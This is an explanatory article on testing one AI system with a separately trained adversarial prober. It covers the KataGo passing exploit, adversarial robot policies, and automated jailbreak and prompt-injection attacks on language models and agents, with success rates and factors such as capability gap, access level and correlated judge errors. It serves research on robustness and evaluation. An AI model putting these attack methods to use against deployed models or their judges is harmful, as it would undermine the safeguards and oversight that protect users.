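# Testing an AI system with a second, separately trained AI system

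## What it means to test one AI system with another

Developers usually measure an AI system by how well it does on average. They can also train a second AI system to make the first one fail, and then study the failures it finds. In the best-known case, from the board game Go, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, at settings where KataGo is superhuman (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). The attacking program loses to amateurs, and it ranked at around 17 kyu, a novice's grade, during a month of open play on a public server.

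The winning program is not a better Go player than KataGo. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to a casual player, so no single scale of skill can rank all four. Wang and colleagues took these results as the sign that they had found a specific weakness in KataGo. They would have hesitated to call the program an attack if it had won by being stronger all round, though that would also have been interesting.

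### Target, prober and access

The *target* is the trained system under test, and many papers call it the victim or the defender. The *prober* is the separately trained system that searches for the target's failures. Papers call it the adversary, the attacker or the red-teamer. A target is *frozen* if its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same while the prober trains against it.

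Freezing the target is partly a convenience, because its moves then become part of the environment. This turns a two-player game into a single-player problem that ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) can solve. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Policies* that freezing is also realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that further training cannot introduce new faults.

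What a prober can find also depends on its access. With *black-box* access, it receives only the target's outputs. With *grey-box* access, it can also run the target's network on any input. Wang and colleagues gave their prober this kind of access, so it could run the network even on Go positions that had never come up in play. *White-box* access adds the weights and the gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. Usage varies, so the label on a published result needs checking. The US standards agency NIST (2025) counts everything between minimal and full knowledge as grey-box, including an attacker who has the model's parameters but not its training data. Under the definitions above, that attacker has white-box access.

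A system's *training domain* is the data, input type and task it was trained on, including during pretraining. The training domains of the prober and target often overlap more than the word "separate" suggests. The Go prober started from random weights, but it learned the same game as KataGo, with a similar network and training procedure. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) built both the prober and the target from one language model, Gopher, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*.

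The prober looks for *brittleness*, which is good average performance combined with severe failure on some inputs that the tested system should be able to handle. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) similarly describes a brittle component as one that works well within some bounds and breaks outside them. Good average performance is weak evidence against brittleness. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026), a study of 12 language models, found that high accuracy on safety questions did not imply low brittleness.

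*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) ties brittleness to inputs that depart from the training distribution, and distinguishes departures that arise on their own from those an adversary designs. In games between simulated humanoid robots, Gleave and colleagues compared trained probers with opponents that moved at random or not at all. In a game where one robot must stop another from crossing a line, the random and motionless opponents won less than 1% of the time, while a trained prober won 86% without ever standing up. But strange behavior alone is sometimes enough to win. In a penalty shootout, the random and motionless opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of games.

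### Three arrangements

In the oldest arrangement, there is no prober, and people write a fixed set of test inputs in advance and run every system on them. This is cheap and repeatable, and it makes the systems' scores directly comparable. It can also find failures that a prober misses. Perez and colleagues compared their machine-generated questions with questions that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset. They found that 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the generated ones, and concluded that people and machines were concentrating on different failures.

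A fixed test cannot adapt to the system being tested. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measures how much this matters for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI agent will read. Defences that looked strong against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of cases once the attacks could adapt to them. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 vulnerable cases, so the 50% is a poor estimate of the failure rate across all cases, but it is good evidence that the fixed tests missed some weaknesses. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) adds that an average, such as 90% accuracy under attack, gives no information about the samples that are easiest to attack.

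A prober trained against a finished, frozen target searches for those samples directly. It can find failures that nobody thought to write down, in the same system that people will use. Enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited its weaknesses before their prober did.

The drawback is that the prober searches narrowly, because once one trick works, its reward gives it little reason to look for another. The most aggressive prober that Perez and colleagues trained drew offensive replies from its target more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word. A developer learns a lot about one weakness from that result, but almost nothing about how many others there are. The obvious remedy is to fix that weakness and train a new prober.

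*Co-training* makes that remedy continuous by training the prober and target together, each against the other. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) alternate between the two, freezing the target for a number of steps while the prober learns and then swapping them. They mix harmless requests into the target's training because it could otherwise win by refusing everything. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use a single model in both roles, so their method involves a second system only in a loose sense.

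Co-training can uncover weaknesses that easier ones would have hidden, because the prober has to try other attacks once the easy ones stop working. It also tends to keep the prober's attacks varied. Liu and colleagues measured 17.8% more diversity than with a fixed target, and Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) found in *GPT-Red* that probers trained alone did worse on targets they had not encountered before.

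Co-training is awkward as a test, however, because the target keeps changing. Failures found midway through a run belong to versions that nobody will release. A falling attack success rate (the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which the prober causes a valid failure) may mean that the target has become robust, or only that this prober can no longer find new attacks. There is good reason to consider the second possibility. KataGo and the simulated robots had all learned by self-play, competing against current or earlier versions of the systems in their own training, yet probers trained afterwards against the frozen systems beat them. A co-trained target therefore still needs to be frozen and tested with a new prober.

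Testing one AI system with another resembles training a generative adversarial network. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced a design in which a generator produces samples, a discriminator estimates whether each sample is real or generated, and the two train together. The purpose is to produce a good generator. In theory, training ends when the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator can do no better than assign every sample a probability of one half. A prober, by contrast, is used to find failures in a target that has its own job. Co-training comes closest to the generative design because the prober helps train the target, whereas with a frozen target only the prober is trained.

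### Exploitability

For two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is an exact measure of what a perfect prober would find. Call the target's policy (its rule for choosing moves) π, and let b be the best possible opponent against that particular policy. Write u(b, π) for that opponent's average payoff, and v for the value of the game, which is what the opponent would average if both sides played perfectly. Then

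exploitability(π) = u(b, π) − v.

Some papers, including *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020), average this quantity over the two player positions. Either way, a value of zero means no opponent can do better against the policy than against perfect play.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how exploitability works. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the value of the game is 0. Suppose the target plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock and loses to scissors, for an average of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round. Always playing rock averages 0, and always playing scissors averages 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25. Mixing moves only averages these three figures, so the best any opponent can do is 0.25, which is the target's exploitability.

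Suppose a prober's training went badly and it settled on always playing scissors. It would lose 0.25 a round, and a tester who relied on it would record the target as strong, even though the target is exactly as weak as before. Apart from chance in the measurement, a trained prober's payoff minus the value of the game can fall short of the target's exploitability but never exceed it, so it gives only a lower bound. If the prober wins, the target has a weakness at least that large, but if it loses, the weakness may be of any size.

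A tester that plays a game very well can still miss much of an opponent's weakness. Perfect play in rock-paper-scissors is to choose each move at random a third of the time, and Timbers and colleagues note that this only ties, on average, with an opponent who always plays rock. They measured the same effect in Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker. A solver that played almost perfectly took only 30% of what it could have won from a weak learned player, because perfect play protects against every possible opponent rather than exploiting the mistakes of a particular one.

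*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that computing the best opponent exactly can be hard in general. In large games it is infeasible, because the calculation has to cover the whole tree of possible play, which has around 10^160 decision points in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Timbers and colleagues instead trained an approximate best opponent and tested it on poker strategies simple enough that the exact answer was available. Against random play, it won 8.71 of a possible 8.80 big blinds per game (the big blind is a standard bet). Against a player who always calls, it won only 1.61 of a possible 2.33. An older method with built-in poker knowledge won 2.31 against the same player, because it happens to assume that its opponent always calls.

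Their chess experiment is more worrying. The prober learned to beat a copy of the chess program AlphaZero saved early in training, after 50,000 steps, but failed against every copy from 100,000 steps onward. The later copies may well have been harder to beat, but they were far from perfect, since even with search the final program could not get past the middle levels of Stockfish, a standard chess engine. The team's explanation is that the prober never won a game against them, so it had nothing to learn from.

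In games like chess, exploitability can fail to distinguish a strong program from a weak one. A strong program with one losing line and a program that resigns on the first move are both maximally exploitable. Timbers and colleagues suggest also looking at how much training the prober needed before it won. Wang and colleagues report that training their prober took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

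No rules fix the payoff when language models are tested, so researchers usually have another model judge the replies. Liu and colleagues use such a judge to prove a guarantee for co-training. The judge scores a plain refusal at zero and an unsafe reply below zero. The target can always refuse, so it averages at least zero at equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its policy. If any prompt still drew a reply below zero, the prober could gain by sending that prompt every time, so at equilibrium no prompt draws an unsafe reply. The proof is sound, but "safe" means only that the judge scored the reply as safe, and the team accepts that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. Short of equilibrium, a language-model prober is like the one that learned to always play scissors, and its failures to break the target are only weak evidence that the target is safe.

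### How the method developed

The idea grew out of work on image classifiers. In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to see could make many different classifiers mislabel a picture. Such inputs became known as adversarial examples. These attacks calculated a change to the pixels and needed no second trained system. Gleave and colleagues objected that an attacker can rarely edit what a robot or a trading program observes, and can only influence it by acting in the same environment. So in 2019 they trained opponents against fixed policies, using less than 3% of the timesteps used to train the targets. In 2022 Perez and colleagues used one language model to write questions, another to answer them and a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues credit them with introducing the approach to language models. In July 2026 Wallace and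 colleagues described a prober that OpenAI had co-trained with a population of targets, using roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for its recent production models. OpenAI then used the prober's attacks in training GPT-5.6.

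## Choosing the second system: how independent, how capable, how much access

GPT-Red, OpenAI's prober from July 2026, began as a copy of GPT-5.5, one of its targets. According to Wallace and colleagues, training changed the prober's weights and objective, but it still shared a developer, starting point and pretraining with GPT-5.5. The Go prober played the same game as KataGo but inherited none of its weights.

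Two "separately trained" systems may differ in their weights, starting point, architecture, training data, objective or developer, and a difference in one of these is weak evidence of a difference in the others. For example, two companies may train different architectures on much the same web text, while one company may train two models for opposite purposes from the same starting point. At the extreme, two systems may have no training domain in common, which creates other problems.

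How much this matters depends on what decides whether the target has failed. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt injection using an ordinary program to check whether the target called one particular tool with the right arguments. A blind spot shared by the prober and the target cannot affect that check. The prober also found failures despite sharing the target's weights. Google's Gemini 4 Argon attacked another copy of itself, with up to 320 queries per scenario, and succeeded in 34 of 100 scenarios.

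A language model used as a judge, or *checker*, tends to accept mistakes that it would have made itself. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that, on questions about medical images, every checker was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than wrong answers from other models. This held even though the researchers hid which model had written each answer and adjusted for how lenient each checker was. So a copy of the target seems to be a poor checker, though it may make a good prober.

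### Do separately trained models make the same mistakes?

Using a different model as the checker helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with the 12.7% and 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options.

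Random choice is too low a baseline, since some wrong options are more plausible than others and even unrelated models would tend to choose them. But the comparisons between pairs don't depend on that baseline. On the first leaderboard, a shared developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and a shared base architecture with 7.6. Pairs of average accuracy that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time. On the second leaderboard, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 points more agreement, compared with 2.2 points for a shared developer.

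Choosing models from different developers also doesn't guarantee that they are independent. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy more directly. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of items, so agreement between good models means little on its own. Their measure removes the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

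similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A value of zero means the two models agree as often as independent ones would. The measure also accounts for the probability each model gives each option, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. In a preliminary look at the causes, they found that question difficulty explained little of the trend, and they concluded that switching to a different architecture such as Mamba may not be enough to make a model's errors different.

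Nine models then judged the free-text answers of 39 others, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects accuracy, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for it. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

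The more errors the checker shares with the target, the fewer it can expose. Suppose each system answers 1,000 yes-or-no items and gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, the checker will also be wrong on about 10 of the items the target gets wrong, and will expose the other 90 or so. If they share 60 errors, the checker will expose only 40. Both systems are 90% accurate in either case, so a tester who knows only their accuracies cannot tell which case applies.

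Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that covers both cases. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two error rates and ρ the correlation between the errors. Then

shared error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance alone, which is 0.01 in the example, or 10 items in 1,000. The second term is 0.09ρ, so the two systems would share 60 errors if the correlation ρ were about 0.56.

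Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities on true-or-false claims with 15 open-weight models from five families. In one version, a simple classifier read each model's verdict from its internal activations. The average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. In the example, that drop would cut the unnoticed errors from about 42 to 33. The actual benefit was smaller, with both models accepting 9.8% of the false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in cross-family pairs. With a second type of classifier, cross-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The models' error rates were roughly twice those in the example, so more of the shared errors were due to chance, and some of the models that appeared only in cross-family pairs were less accurate than average.

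When choosing a checker, accuracy matters at least as much as family. If the checker in the example made 50 errors instead of 100, with the correlation still at 0.36, about 29 errors would go unnoticed, a slightly larger improvement than changing families gave.

Adding more checkers helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human labels per item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. For k judges with average correlation φ, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), or 2.2 for this panel. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51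 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%. On two further datasets, the best member was more accurate than the panel.

Errors in forecasts are even more correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions, and cites earlier work that found a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some of the correlation is due to forecasting itself, because an event that surprises everyone gives every forecaster a similar error.

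It is better to measure how different the candidates are than to trust their labels. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, did this without an answer key. They collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed pairs of replies together. If two replies compress much better together than apart, they share structure. After removing the effects of length and character frequencies, they found that pairs of models whose replies had less in common also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The association was modest (an average correlation of −0.22), though it had the same sign on all ten. By majority vote, panels of five models chosen this way gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels. They have not yet tested the measure on agents that use tools.

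### How capable the prober should be

When a prober relies on general ability, picking a weaker model for variety usually loses more than it gains, even if better models make more similar mistakes.

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues studied jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with a harmful request it should refuse. They tested more than 600 pairs of probers and targets, first removing the probers' safety training so that refusals to attack would not distort the results. Each prober used up to four published methods on 50 harmful requests. For each pair, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of those requests for which at least one attempt worked, using the pair's most successful method.

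As a yardstick of general ability they took scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. They converted each score s to log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), and defined the capability gap δ as the prober's log-odds minus the target's. The typical curve across targets was

ln(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

If the prober scores 60% and the target scores 80%, their log-odds are 0.41 and 1.39, so δ is −0.98 and the predicted success rate is 8%. If the scores are swapped, the predicted rate rises to 71%. If they are equal, it is 31%.

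According to the curve, a prober much weaker than its target will find almost nothing, so that result is poor evidence that the target is robust. By the same reasoning, Panfilov and colleagues expect human testers to become less effective as models become more capable than they are.

Results from Kurakin and colleagues in November 2026 support the trend with much newer models, and on prompt injection rather than jailbreaking. They used four Gemini models of increasing capability as probers. Within 150 queries, the first three succeeded in 24%, 23% and 27% of scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the fourth, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded in 66%. Against Argon itself, the first three never succeeded, while Argon succeeded in 13% of scenarios. A tester with only the three weaker probers would therefore have found no successful attacks on Argon. This jump does not entirely isolate the effect of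 capability, because the only prober that succeeded against Argon was also a copy of it.

Their targets fit the trend less well. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash all do well on standard capability tests, but even the weakest of the four Gemini probers succeeded against each of them in more than 90% of scenarios. Panfilov and colleagues had found the opposite with four early Llama models, which were much harder to break than their exam scores implied, probably because of heavy safety training. General ability seems to be a fair guide to how well a model attacks, but a much poorer guide to its resistance.

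Even for attack, the relevant ability may be narrower than what an exam score measures. Panfilov and colleagues found that a prober's success correlated more closely with its scores in subjects such as psychology than with its scores in science and mathematics. Kurakin and colleagues found that success across five probers broadly matched performance on a cybersecurity benchmark. Willingness also matters. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that stronger models wrote more effective injections but that safety-tuned ones sometimes refused to write any.

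The case for a weak prober is that training can replace general ability, as it did for the Go program that amateurs can beat. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a better attacker, even for goals outside its training. *There are Levels to It* (2025) reports that a prober trained against a target with 8 billion parameters also succeeded against larger and closed models. The comparison is cleaner for GPT-Red because it started with the same general ability as GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues tested both on ten tasks that required tricking a coding agent into leaking data. The two did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept making progress.

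Panfilov and colleagues accept that their curve may miss such specialists, because an exam score doesn't measure what attack training adds. They also point out that probers trained to break one model often do poorly against newer ones. Specialisation can also make attacks less varied. On average, the trained versions of Qwen3-8B produced slightly less varied successful attacks than the untrained model. An extra reward for variety helped in some runs and made others collapse.

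A prober can also gain experience without any change to its weights. Kurakin and colleagues normally gave their probers a fixed list of strategies that had worked before. When they started with an empty list and let Argon add to it as it went through the scenarios, Argon's success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 queries rose from 66% to 95%. The weaker prober's rate rose from 27% to 39%. So a capable prober can look much weaker than it is if it has to start each attack afresh.

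### How much the prober may see

Black-box access is enough to train a prober by reinforcement learning, as Gleave and colleagues did against their simulated robots. But it matters whether that access includes the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. When Kurakin and colleagues let Gemini 3.8 Flash read the target's reasoning, the share of scenarios in which it succeeded within 150 queries rose from 27% to 39% against a copy of itself, and from 0% to 8% against Argon.

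Grey-box access let the Go prober work out KataGo's replies before making a move. For language models, the term usually refers to a partial view of the internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it for access to things like internal activations or next-word probabilities. These probabilities make measurements less noisy, and a prober can use them to detect a drop in the target's confidence before its answer changes. Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red's access as black-box, but it often received the probabilities of the target's words, which makes it grey-box in Charnock and colleagues' terms.

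White-box access can make a prober stronger. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) found that probers that could observe a target's internal state performed better than black-box ones, both early in training and at the end. The tests covered two-player games and text-generating models.

Hofer and colleagues found the reverse in a test of prompt injection against Qwen3-4B, another small open model. A gradient-based white-box method succeeded in 24.1% of attempts, while a black-box method in which another language model rewrote the attack after each failure succeeded in 45.2%. They attribute the white-box method's lower success rate to unstable optimisation at reasonable computing budgets. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of access, because the black-box method used GPT-5, a far stronger model than the target, to write its attacks. A white-box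 prober can always ignore the weights, so extra access cannot reduce what the best possible prober would achieve, and it fails to help only when the tester has no good method for using it.

Limited access gives a more realistic test of what an outsider could do to a model that runs on a company's servers. Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red change only one tool response, or a few unimportant files, in each task. They also limited its number of queries and gave no reward for attacks that broke the rules. With more control, it might have spent its training on failures that no real attacker could cause. Attackers can also be limited in what they know about the task, which Hofer and colleagues treat separately from access to the model. An attacker may know exactly what the user has asked for, or may need one injection that works across tasks it has never seen.

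White-box access is the realistic case for models with public weights, since anyone can compute the gradients. It is also the better choice when a developer wants to know whether a weakness exists at all, not just whether today's attackers could find it. The query limit also affects how many weaknesses a test finds. Argon's success rate against itself was 13% after 150 queries and 34% after 320, so a tester who stopped at 150 would have missed more than half of the failures found by 320.

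Testers outside the company often have little say in these choices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that their access is often limited to black-box queries and depends on the developer's discretion. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside organisations had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that deeper access would help evaluators miss fewer dangerous abilities, but that it also carries risks. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and an evaluator who learns how to get past the safeguards could leak or misuse that knowledge. They suggest giving evaluators tools that run on the model's internals without handing over the weights. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access without defining it, and Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, the lowest being black-box access with minimal information.

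| Choice | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prober that starts as a copy of the target | Matches the target's general ability | Passes its own kind of mistake if it also judges |
| Checker from another family or developer | Somewhat less correlated errors | Small benefit, which lower accuracy can cancel |
| Prober at least as capable as the target | Finds failures that weaker probers miss | May refuse to attack; may not exist for the newest models |
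| Weak prober trained for the task | Can beat targets with far more general ability | Narrow attacks that may fail on newer targets |
| Black-box access | Realistic for attacks on hosted models | Misses weaknesses that need more queries or information |
| Grey-box access | Less noisy feedback on each attempt | Can expose design details; definitions vary |
| White-box access | Best chance of finding a hidden weakness | Security risk; little gain without a good method |

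## Training an opponent against a fixed game player

Probers are easiest to build for games, because the rules determine who has won and the tester needs no judge. Researchers also used games to work out how to train a prober against a frozen target.

### From two players to one

Gleave and colleagues start from a two-player Markov game, a standard model of two agents acting in the same changing world. At each step, the world is in a state s, the prober takes an action x, and the target takes an action y. A function T(s, x, y) gives the probability of each possible next state s′, and the prober receives a reward R(s, x, y, s′). In a zero-sum game, the target's reward is the negative of the prober's.

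Such a game is hard to learn while both players are adapting, because an action that works today may fail once the opponent has changed. A frozen target doesn't change. Its policy π may still involve chance, but it gives each action the same probability every time the same state comes up. The target's action can therefore move inside the functions:

T′(s, x) = T(s, x, y) and R′(s, x, s′) = R(s, x, y, s′), where y follows π(· | s).

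T′ and R′ depend only on the state and the prober's own action, so they define a one-player problem, called a Markov decision process. The prober's task is to maximise the expected value of

R′₀ + γR′₁ + γ²R′₂ + …

Here R′₀, R′₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number just below 1 (0.99 in these experiments) that gives later rewards slightly less weight.

Suppose a goalkeeper in a penalty shootout has a fixed strategy of diving left 70% of the time and right 30%, and a shot scores 20% of the time if the keeper dives towards it and 90% if not. A shot to the left then scores with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41, and a shot to the right with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The kicker can estimate these probabilities without knowing how the keeper chooses, by shooting many times to each side and counting the goals. If the keeper were still learning,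 it would start diving right more often, and the counts would go out of date.

A prober with black-box access has to learn by this kind of trial and error, because it can't calculate T′ without knowing π, even if it knows the game's physics exactly.

The same reduction works for games that are not zero-sum, but a low score for the target in these games is poor evidence of a fault. Even a perfect driver cannot avoid every crash with a car that is trying to hit them, and a perfect teammate does badly if its partner refuses to cooperate. Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games for this reason. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports a training method that prevents probers from sabotaging themselves to hurt the target and still finds non-trivial failures in pretrained policies.

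### Robots that win by falling over

The targets in the 2019 experiments were simulated robots that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1,360 million timesteps. The prober trained for 20 million, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. It received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. Gleave and colleagues trained five probers against each target and kept the best, which is fair here because one working opponent is enough to expose a weakness.

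In the game where a runner must get past a blocker, Bansal's own blocker won 47% of games. The prober won 86%, lying on the ground in a contorted posture while the runner fell over without contact. Random and motionless opponents almost never won this game, so the prober's particular posture mattered, not just being on the ground.

The prober could have affected the runner physically, as an obstacle, or through the runner's inputs. To find out which, the team built a *masked* runner, which had the same network but always received a typical starting position in place of the opponent's real one. Masking hurt the runner against the ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. Against the prober, the masked runner won 99% of games, so the prober had been winning through what the runner observed. An ideal reasoner never loses by receiving extra information, because it can ignore it,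 but the runner did worse when it could see the prober's position.

The prober had less success where the rules limited its posture. In a sumo game, where a robot loses if it falls, the prober learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88% of games, one target fell over trying to tackle it. Against two other targets, which differed only in the random seed used to train them, the prober won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best ordinary opponents did.

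Gleave and colleagues suspected that a target is more vulnerable when the prober controls more of its input. They compared sumo between Humanoids, whose joint positions take 24 numbers to describe, with sumo between four-legged robots called Ants, whose joint positions take 15. The prober won far less often against the Ants. This supports the hypothesis only weakly, because a four-legged robot is also harder to topple.

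They also recorded each target's internal activations while it played an ordinary opponent, fitted a statistical model to them, and used the model to score how normal the activations were against other opponents. The prober produced the least normal activations. Random opponents produced activations that were almost as unusual, but they hardly ever won at sumo or against the runner, so unusual activations can't be the whole explanation. The prober had found unusual inputs that also led to bad actions.

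Self-play, which is meant to make a player robust, can settle at a point where neither side gains from a small change but a very different opponent would win easily. Training the opponent from random weights makes it more likely to end up that different.

### Putting the target's network inside the search

KataGo, which plays Go, is a much harder test than the robots, because they were not especially good at their games and a stronger system might be expected to lack such weaknesses. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty crossings next to it are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones. Players may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores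 one point for every crossing their stones occupy and one for every empty crossing in areas that only their stones border.

KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The search then explores possible continuations, adding one position at a time. Each addition is a *visit*, and more visits make for stronger play. At its own turns in this imagined game, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

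V(c) + α P(c) √N / (1 + n(c)).

V(c) is the average estimate for the positions already explored through move c, and P(c) is the network's probability for that move. N is the number of positions explored beyond the current one, and n(c) is how many of those were reached through c. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours promising moves that the search has not explored much.

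At the opponent's turns, an ordinary search uses the same rule in reverse, looking for the reply that its own network rates worst for the player. This makes sense in self-play, where the opponent has the same network, but it hides the target's mistakes from a prober. Suppose a trap wins unless the target finds one saving reply, and the target's network gives that reply a probability of 10%. A thorough ordinary search would rate the trap as worthless because it assumes the target will find the saving reply, even though the trap works against this target nine times in ten.

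Wang and colleagues therefore changed the search. At the target's turns, their prober runs KataGo's network on the position and samples a reply from its probabilities. This predicts KataGo perfectly if it plays without search, but underestimates its skill if it searches. A slower version simulates KataGo's whole search at each of those turns, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses. Simulating part of the search can also help. In 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, the prober lost nine, and in five of those it had made a mistake in a winning position. Simulating 10 of KataGo's visits corrected two of the five mistakes, and simulating 100,000 corrected them all.

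Training followed KataGo's procedure, except that the prober learned only from its own moves in games against the frozen target. Learning from both sides' moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. The prober's network had 6 blocks of layers to KataGo's 40 and needed about a fiftieth of the computation for each position.

The prober started from random weights because grey-box access ruled out copying KataGo's. Wang and colleagues also thought that a random start would favor finding weaknesses over becoming a stronger Go player. But a random player loses almost every game against KataGo, so its reward provides little guidance. KataGo's design partly solved this problem, because the network also learns to predict things such as who will own each point on the board, and a lost game still provides training for those predictions.

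The rest came from a *curriculum*, a series of increasingly strong targets. KataGo's developers have published its whole training history, so the prober could start against an early version and move on to the next once it was winning more than half its games. After it reached the latest version, the team increased the target's search in steps from one visit to 131,072 and required a 75% win rate to advance.

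In parallel, Timbers and colleagues built a similar prober. It also consults the target's policy during its search, and in games such as poker it uses that policy to infer which hidden cards the target probably holds. In Go, probers trained directly against two versions of AlphaZero, each searching 800 positions per move, won roughly 20% of games against one and 40% against the other. With a curriculum that raised AlphaZero's search in stages from 1 to 800 positions, the win rate reached about 90%. Wang and colleagues give the same results as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. They estimate that this AlphaZero's strength was anywhere from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly above the best, so it is less clearly superhuman than KataGo.

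### The passing exploit

Wang and colleagues first trained a prober against KataGo without search. In this setting, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player. The prober won 1,047 of 1,048 games. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100, an Nvidia graphics chip. KataGo's training had taken at least 15,881 such days, so the prober needed about 0.13% as much computation.

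The prober won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secured one corner and left stray stones in the much larger area that KataGo dominated. A good player would consider those stones doomed, but until KataGo captured them, the area did not count as its territory. When KataGo passed, the prober passed too, and the game ended with the prober ahead.

KataGo's network was badly wrong about these positions. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After playing its last stone, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5% and predicted an average winning margin of 134.5 points. It was actually one pass away from losing by an average of 86 points. The prober's far smaller network predicted its own win rate almost exactly, at 98.6% against a true 98.8%, so the positions were not too hard for a neural network to judge. Wang and colleagues think KataGo more likely misjudged them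 because it had seen nothing similar in self-play.

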